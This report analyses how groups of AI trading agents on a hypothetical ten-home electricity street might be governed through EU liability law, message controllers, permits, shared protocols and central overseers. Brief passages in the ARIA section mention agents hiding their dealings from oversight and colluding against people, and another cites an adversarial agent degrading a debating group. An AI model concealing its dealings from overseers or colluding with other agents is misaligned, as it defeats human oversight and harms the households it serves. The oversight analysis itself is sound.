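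Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including a missing update that was necessary for safety. Maker A can send updates to homes 1 to 4, so its responsibility doesn't end when the gateways are sold. It can't exclude this liability in its terms of use. But if a household ignored an available fix and its own property was damaged, a court could reduce its compensation.

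The Directive also handles connected products better than the AI Act's definition of a safety component. When a court decides whether a gateway is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. A maker whose gateways trade with other makers' gateways would struggle to argue that the connection was unforeseeable.

Under the Directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for injury, property damage, lost or corrupted private data, and the losses that follow from these. There is no minimum sum. If the blackout spoiled $60 worth of food in each home, the residents might have a claim, but the Directive wouldn't cover $60 of lost working time. It also wouldn't cover home 9's loss in the double sale, because home 9 lost only money. Home 9 would have to rely on its contract with home 4 under national law,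 which the Directive leaves in place.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers create or supply it outside a commercial activity. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, points out that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. The exemption doesn't protect a company that builds volunteers' code into a gateway it sells, because a manufacturer is liable for defective components it integrates.

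Electricity is also a product under the Directive, so a household that sold power as a business could be liable as a manufacturer if a faulty supply damaged a neighbour's freezer.

### Three versions of the street

Who has which duties depends on how the residents obtain their agents. In the table, "nobody" means nobody under these two laws, and the first two rows apply only if the agents are high-risk.

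| Duty | One company supplies and runs the agents | Three makers share a trading standard | Residents install open software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for logging and human oversight | The company | Each maker, for its own gateways | Unclear, since volunteers may not be placing anything on the market |
| Supervise the agents in use and keep the logs | The company | Nobody, if the households are private users | Nobody, if the households are private users |
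| Pay for injury or property damage from defective software | The company | Each maker whose product is defective | Nobody, if the developers are volunteers |
| Keep the combined load within the cable's limit | The company, as part of making its system safe | Nobody for the street as a whole | Nobody |

The company that runs all ten agents is both provider and deployer. It can read every log and compare the total load with the cable's limit, so it would be able to carry out the Act's logging and oversight duties. However, those duties do not apply to it before December 2027, and will apply after that only if the agents are high-risk.

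If three makers supply the gateways, each gateway has a provider, but the street as a whole has none. The makers would have to design their gateways for human oversight, but the households would have no duty to oversee them. The body that writes the shared standard probably has no duties either, because it doesn't supply an AI system and the recital on software excludes mere information from the definition of a product.

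The Directive partly makes up for this after a blackout. If the gateways of two or more makers are defective and cause the same damage, a resident can claim the whole sum from one maker without having to divide the harm among ten trades. That maker can then seek a share from the others. The resident still has to show that a gateway without a check on the cable's load is defective. A court can order a maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely. But some of the evidence may be on the neighbours' gateways, and the Directive's disclosure rules cover only what the parties to the case hold.

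Open software leaves the largest gap. The developers may be exempt under both laws, and the households are private users. The company that made the gateway is liable for defects in the device itself, but not for software it neither supplied nor approved. The publisher of the open-weight model may have duties under the AI Act, but these concern the model and not the street's trades. An injured neighbour would have to sue another household for negligence or breach of contract, if national law allows it.

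Enforcement also becomes harder. Authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, and can ask online services to block access to it. Neither power helps much when no company supplies the system and the model runs on a home gateway.

### Visible systems and local ones

Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *Local AI Governance* that rules and technical safeguards generally assume that AI runs in large data centres, where companies can monitor its use and regulators can find it. Even an open model usually needs an expensive, visible installation if it runs in a data centre. On a personal computer, the same kind of model can run without an internet connection, and its user can remove the safeguards.

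His proposed technical remedies are tools that track where content came from, safe computing environments that users can configure, and oversight of open-source software by many independent contributors. The political ones are governance by several overlapping authorities, community participation in making the rules, and "safe harbours" that protect responsible developers and users from liability.

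Of these, the safe computing environment would be the most useful on the street, because it could limit what an agent does without sending a household's data to a regulator. Content tracking targets fake images and propaganda more than electricity trades. A safe harbour would add little for volunteer developers in the EU, who are already exempt from the Directive, and could leave an injured neighbour with even fewer people to sue. Sokhansanj also acknowledges that evidence about the misuse of local AI is limited and that researchers mostly extrapolate from data-centre systems.

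The opposing view is that most local AI still has an owner and a seller, and existing liability law covers both. The street example largely supports this. Home 4's household is liable for the double sale under its contract, and the makers may be liable for the blackout. The AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, and *Regulating AI Agents* also recommends looking beyond it to contract law, tort law (the rules on compensation for harm) and financial regulation.

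Liability is the better way to decide who pays for damage, except when the owner is anonymous or the software comes from volunteers. It is less suited to oversight, because a lawsuit comes after the damage and few people will sue over 60 cents. The prospect of paying may persuade a maker to add a load check, but it doesn't let anyone see what the whole street is doing. Sokhansanj's criticism is therefore strongest for oversight, because the AI Act assigns it to deployers, and the street may not have any.

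### How well the Act fits groups of agents

*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act applies to agents in principle but fits them poorly. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries, that its risks stay fairly stable after release and that each participant has a defined role. But an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it gets later, often from suppliers who are neither providers nor deployers.

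The Act partly addresses interaction by requiring high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from contact with other systems. But each provider has this duty only for its own product, and no provider can see the whole group. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests that the EU's AI Office or another central body could pool the information that companies already report. That might reveal a fault common to all of maker A's gateways, but not the load on one street's cable, because nobody reports it.

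Recent California and New York laws on advanced AI place the main duties on large developers rather than tying them to a system's intended use, so nobody has to decide whether a trading agent is a safety component. These laws could cover the publisher of the street's model if it is large enough, but they would have little effect on the three small gateway makers and none on the households.

For each risk, the Australian framework by Reid and colleagues identifies the organisation able to apply a control, or describes the gap if no organisation can. Applied to the street with three makers, this method would show that nobody supervises the agents in use. The framework makes no policy recommendations, and it isn't a law, so filling the gap would take an agreement among the makers or a new legal duty.

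## Oversight through shared protocols and rules

If the three makers agree that no home may export more than 10 kilowatts in any half-hour slot, they still have to make every gateway follow the rule. No server checks the trades, and some owners may have changed their gateway's software.

### A controller beside each agent

Minsky and Ungureanu, in *Law-Governed Interaction* (2000), describe a way to do this for agents that different organisations have built and that have no reason to trust each other. Each agent gets a controller, a trusted program that handles all its messages to the group. Every controller applies the same written set of rules, called the law. The law covers only messages, not how agents work internally, so the three makers' gateways can run different models.

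Under the export cap, a sale from home 4 to home 6 would work like this:

1. Home 4's agent sends its controller a message that commits it to deliver 5 kilowatts to home 6.
2. The controller looks up how much home 4 may still export in that slot. It keeps this figure itself, and the agent can't change it.
3. If at least 5 kilowatts remain, the controller subtracts 5 and forwards the message with a fingerprint of the law attached. Otherwise it drops the message.
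4. Home 6's controller compares the fingerprint with that of its own law and rejects the message if they differ.
5. It then applies the law to the incoming message and passes it to home 6's agent.

The law can also cover failures and deadlines. If home 6's controller is unreachable, a rule can give home 4 its 5 kilowatts back. Another rule can restore every home's full allowance when a new slot begins.

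A controller has only the information in the messages it receives. The cap would block home 4's double sale if both sales were for the same half-hour slot, because delivering 3 kilowatt-hours in that time takes 6 kilowatts, and the two sales together would take 12. But two sales of 2 kilowatt-hours in the same slot would take only 8 kilowatts, so the controller would approve both even if the battery held only 2 kilowatt-hours.

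Agents join voluntarily, and the law binds only the messages they send under it. They have a strong reason to join if they need something only members can get. Home 4 could offer power outside the system, but it would find no buyers if the other homes bought only through a controller.

A household could tamper with a controller on its own gateway. Minsky and Ungureanu were mainly concerned with accidental violations. Where cheating is a risk, they advise using controllers run by a trusted authority, although this slows messages down. By their estimates, a message that takes 100 milliseconds over the internet would take about 102 with controllers on the agents' own machines, 202 through a central coordinator and 302 with controllers elsewhere. These delays don't matter for half-hour slots. The electricity meter might be a good place for the controller, since the household doesn't own it, but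 the grid company would then have some control over the trading.

The design still has one small central component, a program called the secretary, which holds the list of members and gives each new controller the law. Messages between members don't pass through it, so the homes could keep trading if it failed, but no new members could join.

### What local checks cannot enforce

The export cap would not have prevented the blackout. Homes 1 to 5 each sold exactly 10 kilowatts, so their controllers would have approved all ten trades, and the cable would still have carried 65 kilowatts against a limit of 62. A controller can use only the message it is checking and its own agent's record, neither of which shows the total load on the cable.

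A lower cap would work but would waste capacity. If each of the five sellers could export only 5 kilowatts, the cable would carry 40 kilowatts on the mild evening, although it had room for four more trades.

Minsky and Ungureanu's main example suggests a better method. They limit the load on a shared database by having a regulator give users a budget of queries, which they can pass to one another. On the street, the grid company could issue nine permits per slot, each good for one 5-kilowatt sale to homes 6 to 10. A seller's controller uses up a permit with each sale. If a home gives a permit to a neighbour, its controller deducts the permit before forwarding it, so the total never rises. The tenth trade would fail, and the cable would carry 60 kilowatts.

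Local checks can therefore enforce a total that somebody has already set, but they can't determine what it should be. On the colder evening, nine permits would allow 70 kilowatts and trip the cable, so the right number is seven. No controller could calculate this, because heaters and kettles don't send trading messages. A controller also couldn't stop a household from charging its car with power from its ordinary supplier, because that involves no trade.

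Rules about patterns across the group have a similar problem. Controllers can't enforce a law that forbids sellers to raise their prices together if each controller sees only one home's messages. They could instead forward every message to a single agent that checks the whole group. Minsky and Ungureanu point out that this can enforce anything a central coordinator could, with the advantage that the controllers can stop one home from flooding that agent with messages. But it brings back the bottleneck and single point of failure they wanted to avoid.

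### From commands to protocols

A permit system prevents a forbidden sale, whereas a fine punishes it afterwards. Hu and Rong argue that the governance of decentralised AI has to move towards prevention of this kind, through protocols, the technical rules by which agents interact. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Laws and penalties work only on people whom authorities can find and who can change the system.
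2. Some decentralised systems have no such person.
3. Technical constraints don't need one. A barrier between two lanes stops a car whatever the driver knows about traffic law.
4. Even an agent without a known owner depends on shared technology, such as a blockchain or sealed hardware, and the people who build that technology are easier to find.
5. Governance should therefore concentrate on those builders, so that forbidden actions fail instead of being punished.

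Hu and Rong borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules. A regulative rule governs something people can already do, as a speed limit governs driving, while a constitutive rule defines what counts as doing it, as the rules of chess define a move. The permit system uses a constitutive rule, under which a sale without a permit doesn't count as a sale and the buyer's controller ignores it.

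Premise 2 is true of Tornado Cash but not of the street, where every owner is known and can unplug a gateway. The argument for using protocols there is speed, since a controller checks each trade before it happens, while a court can act only months later. Premise 4 is also less convincing for edge devices, because agents that run open-weight models and trade over a local link don't need a blockchain or sealed hardware. If their software comes from volunteers, the households can remove any constraint they dislike.

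Hu and Rong give two examples, both draft standards for Ethereum. ERC-8004 sets up registries of agents' identities, reputations and checked work, and an agent that doesn't register can't be found through them or build a reputation. ERC-8183 withholds payment until an evaluator confirms the job is done. On the street, a similar rule could withhold home 9's money until a meter confirms the delivery. In May 2026 neither draft was mature or widely used, and both govern only agents that choose to use them.

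Because protocols can have a great deal of power, Hu and Rong set four ethical conditions for them. The last column applies each condition to the permits.

| Condition | What it requires | Question for the street |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | The people who set the rules have proper authority to do so | Did the households approve the permit system? |
| Contestability | People can challenge, revise and override the rules | Can home 4 appeal against a refusal? |
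| Transparency | People can understand the effects and trade-offs as well as read the code | Can a resident find out why there are only seven permits tonight? |
| Non-domination | Nobody can use the design to exercise arbitrary power over others | Could the grid company withhold permits from a household that complains? |

### Three objections to rule by protocol

If AI developers write the shared protocol, they could charge for permits or favour their own customers. Hu and Rong accept that protocol designers and standards bodies may gain too much power, often with less democratic accountability than the regulators they displace. They also concede that no existing proposal fully meets the conditions they set.

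Agents may also leave for a protocol with weaker rules. Hu and Rong reply that it is easier to coordinate a few builders than to find many anonymous owners, which is plausible for large blockchains. Agents will stay if the protocol gives them something they need, such as confirmed meter readings or access to payments. Making it harder to leave helps the rules hold, but it also gives whoever controls that service more power to impose unfair terms.

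Finally, bad rules may be hard to change. Some blockchain programs cannot be edited after launch, and even the street's ordinary software would need a coordinated update. Suppose maker A's four homes adopt a new law and the other six keep the old one. The fingerprints no longer match between the two groups, so only 21 of the 45 pairs of homes can still trade (6 among the four and 15 among the six), unless each law includes rules for dealing with homes under the other. Hu and Rong recommend upgrade procedures, the option of splitting off under different rules, and expiry clauses. An expiry date suits the street best, because the households would have to reconsider the permits regularly even if nobody had complained.

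### Several authorities at once

In polycentric governance, several independent authorities operate in the same domain, so the street doesn't need a single rule-maker. The household can limit what its agent spends, the maker can fix the software, the payment service can hold back money, and the grid company can limit the load on the cable.

Reid and colleagues discuss polycentric governance for agents in open environments, where no common framework exists. They offer organisations two ways to operate there. One is to give the agent so few tools and such a narrow task that even a hostile counterparty can't make it do much harm. The other is to let a more capable agent follow shared voluntary standards, for which it must be able to:

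- connect to trusted infrastructure that supports those standards
- find other agents that follow them
- verify that those agents really do.

In either case, they advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary. In one experiment they cite, a single persuasive adversary lowered the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points.

The table lists some of the controls they discuss, with a possible supplier on the street for each.

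| Control | Who could supply it | On the street | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on spending, tools and rate of action | The agent's operator | The household | Suitable thresholds are hard to choose |
| Signed tools, and suspicion of whatever they return | Tool publishers and the operator | The makers and the household | A signature doesn't make a tool's output safe |
| Verified identity | A widely trusted issuer | The grid company | No such issuer exists for agents in general |
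| Reputation records that fake agents can't inflate | Several platforms together | A residents' association | No system in use meets the requirements |
| An emergency halt across platforms | Their operators, acting jointly | The makers and the payment service | Nobody has brought the operators together, and their legal protection is unclear |
| Monitoring of the whole group | Participants who pool their data | The grid company, for the load | Methods for open environments are at an early stage |

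Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could become the missing identity issuer for agents. They compare this role to that of Let's Encrypt, a free service that made encrypted connections standard on the web by issuing certificates automatically. Payment companies have already built part of what is needed. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase.

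Shared infrastructure can become unreliable. Reid and colleagues cite research which found that, among servers that offer tools to agents, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. An agent looking for a trustworthy tool may therefore be relying on another agent's unreviewed work.

With several authorities, no single one can abuse or neglect all the controls. But each may assume that another is checking, and extra authorities don't help if none of them has the relevant information. Before the blackout, the households, makers and payment service could all have approved every trade under their own rules without knowing the cable's limit, which only the grid company knew.

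### Scaling Trust and virtual agent economies

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) wants to build infrastructure that lets agents make contracts with each other securely and without intermediaries. The programme's founding document, *Scaling Trust* (2026), warns that agents will otherwise deal through platforms that become single points of control and can see everything. In one of its examples, a delivery vehicle's agent pays a small pollution fee to the agents of the residents whose street it enters, a deal too small for people to negotiate themselves.

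The programme has three tracks: open-source tools, fundamental research and an "Arena" for testing agents against attackers. The tools should help an agent work out its user's security requirements, negotiate common terms, choose or design a protocol that meets them, and report back in a way the user can check. In the Arena, agents will score points for completing tasks and keeping to their security rules, while other teams try to make them break those rules.

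Some of this could make oversight harder. ARIA lists new things agents could do for each other, including hiding the true nature of their dealings from oversight. It also acknowledges that agents skilled in cryptography might collude against people. A contract that only its parties can read protects a household's privacy, but it could also hide a price agreement between two sellers.

The main test, ARIA's Arena, has yet to begin. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page puts the programme's funding at nearly £50 million and describes the Arena as a physical space in the UK where agents will run small businesses, make payments and operate machines. ARIA originally planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. It has already funded short exploratory projects. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one on whether agents can design,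 negotiate and follow their own rules of interaction.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, put more emphasis on supervision in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They expect agents to form markets that move too fast for people to check each deal. They want designers to control how "permeable" these markets are, meaning how easily trouble inside can spread to the ordinary economy. One suggestion is a separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for money. On the street, this could contain the losses from fraud, but a blackout would still affect homes.

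They propose three levels of oversight:

1. AI overseers watch the market in real time, enforce simple rules and flag anything suspicious.
2. Automated systems put a temporary hold on the flagged accounts or transactions and collect evidence.
3. Human experts decide the cases that are new, complex or especially serious.

In the double sale, software could hold both payments until the meter readings arrived, and a person would get involved only if the readings were disputed. This would make good use of human attention. However, an AI overseer built on the same model as the agents might miss the errors they share.

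The levels also depend on a tamper-proof record of everything the agents do, which would reveal a lot about each household. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs to protect private details. They recommend trying such markets in supervised pilots, for example on a university campus's energy grid, which would closely resemble the ten homes, but they report no pilot of their own.

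Law-governed interaction has been tested the most directly of the proposals for rules without a central controller. A prototype controller handled between 290 and 390 events a second on a late-1990s computer. The test measured speed and involved no language models, so it doesn't show how agents would behave if they tried to get around the law.

### Whether to add a central overseer

A central overseer could monitor and intervene from one place. It could compare ten trades with the cable's limit, notice that home 4 had sold the same power twice, and suspend an agent without asking nine neighbours to cooperate. An emergency halt also works faster when one body has the authority to order it.

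But one flaw in a central system can expose everybody, as happened on Moltbook. An overseer that sees every trade also learns when people are at home, and if it can suspend any agent, it can punish a household for complaining. If the overseer breaks down, households on the street must either stop trading or trade unsupervised.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that markets and central oversight can work together at different scales. Choosing a design therefore partly means deciding how much the overseer can see and do. In the street example, the cable keeper could issue the permits without reading any trades.

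| | No overseer | Cable keeper | Overseer of every trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing an overload | Only with a low fixed cap | Adjusts the number of permits to the load | Refuses trades that exceed the limit |
| Catching a double sale | The buyers compare records | The buyers compare records | Can detect it immediately |
| Private data it collects | None | The total load and who receives permits | Every household's trades |
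| Effect of a breakdown | None | Trading continues under a low fixed cap | Trading stops or continues unchecked |

The cable keeper looks like the best choice for the street, where an overload is the main shared danger and a cheated buyer can complain. If the keeper failed, each of the five sellers could limit itself to one 5-kilowatt trade per slot, which would keep the cable at 50 kilowatts even on the colder evening.

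A narrow role still leaves some risk. Somebody who broke into the keeper's system could issue too many permits. A controller on the keeper could limit it to nine permits per slot, but nine would still trip the cable on a cold evening. The keeper could also favour some households, so residents need a way to appeal against its decisions and replace it.

The case for an overseer of every trade is stronger when harm is large, fast and visible only by comparing many private transactions. This may be true of agents that trade large sums on financial markets. Even there, the overseer could work from limited data and briefly hold suspicious payments, while a separate body decides on permanent exclusion.
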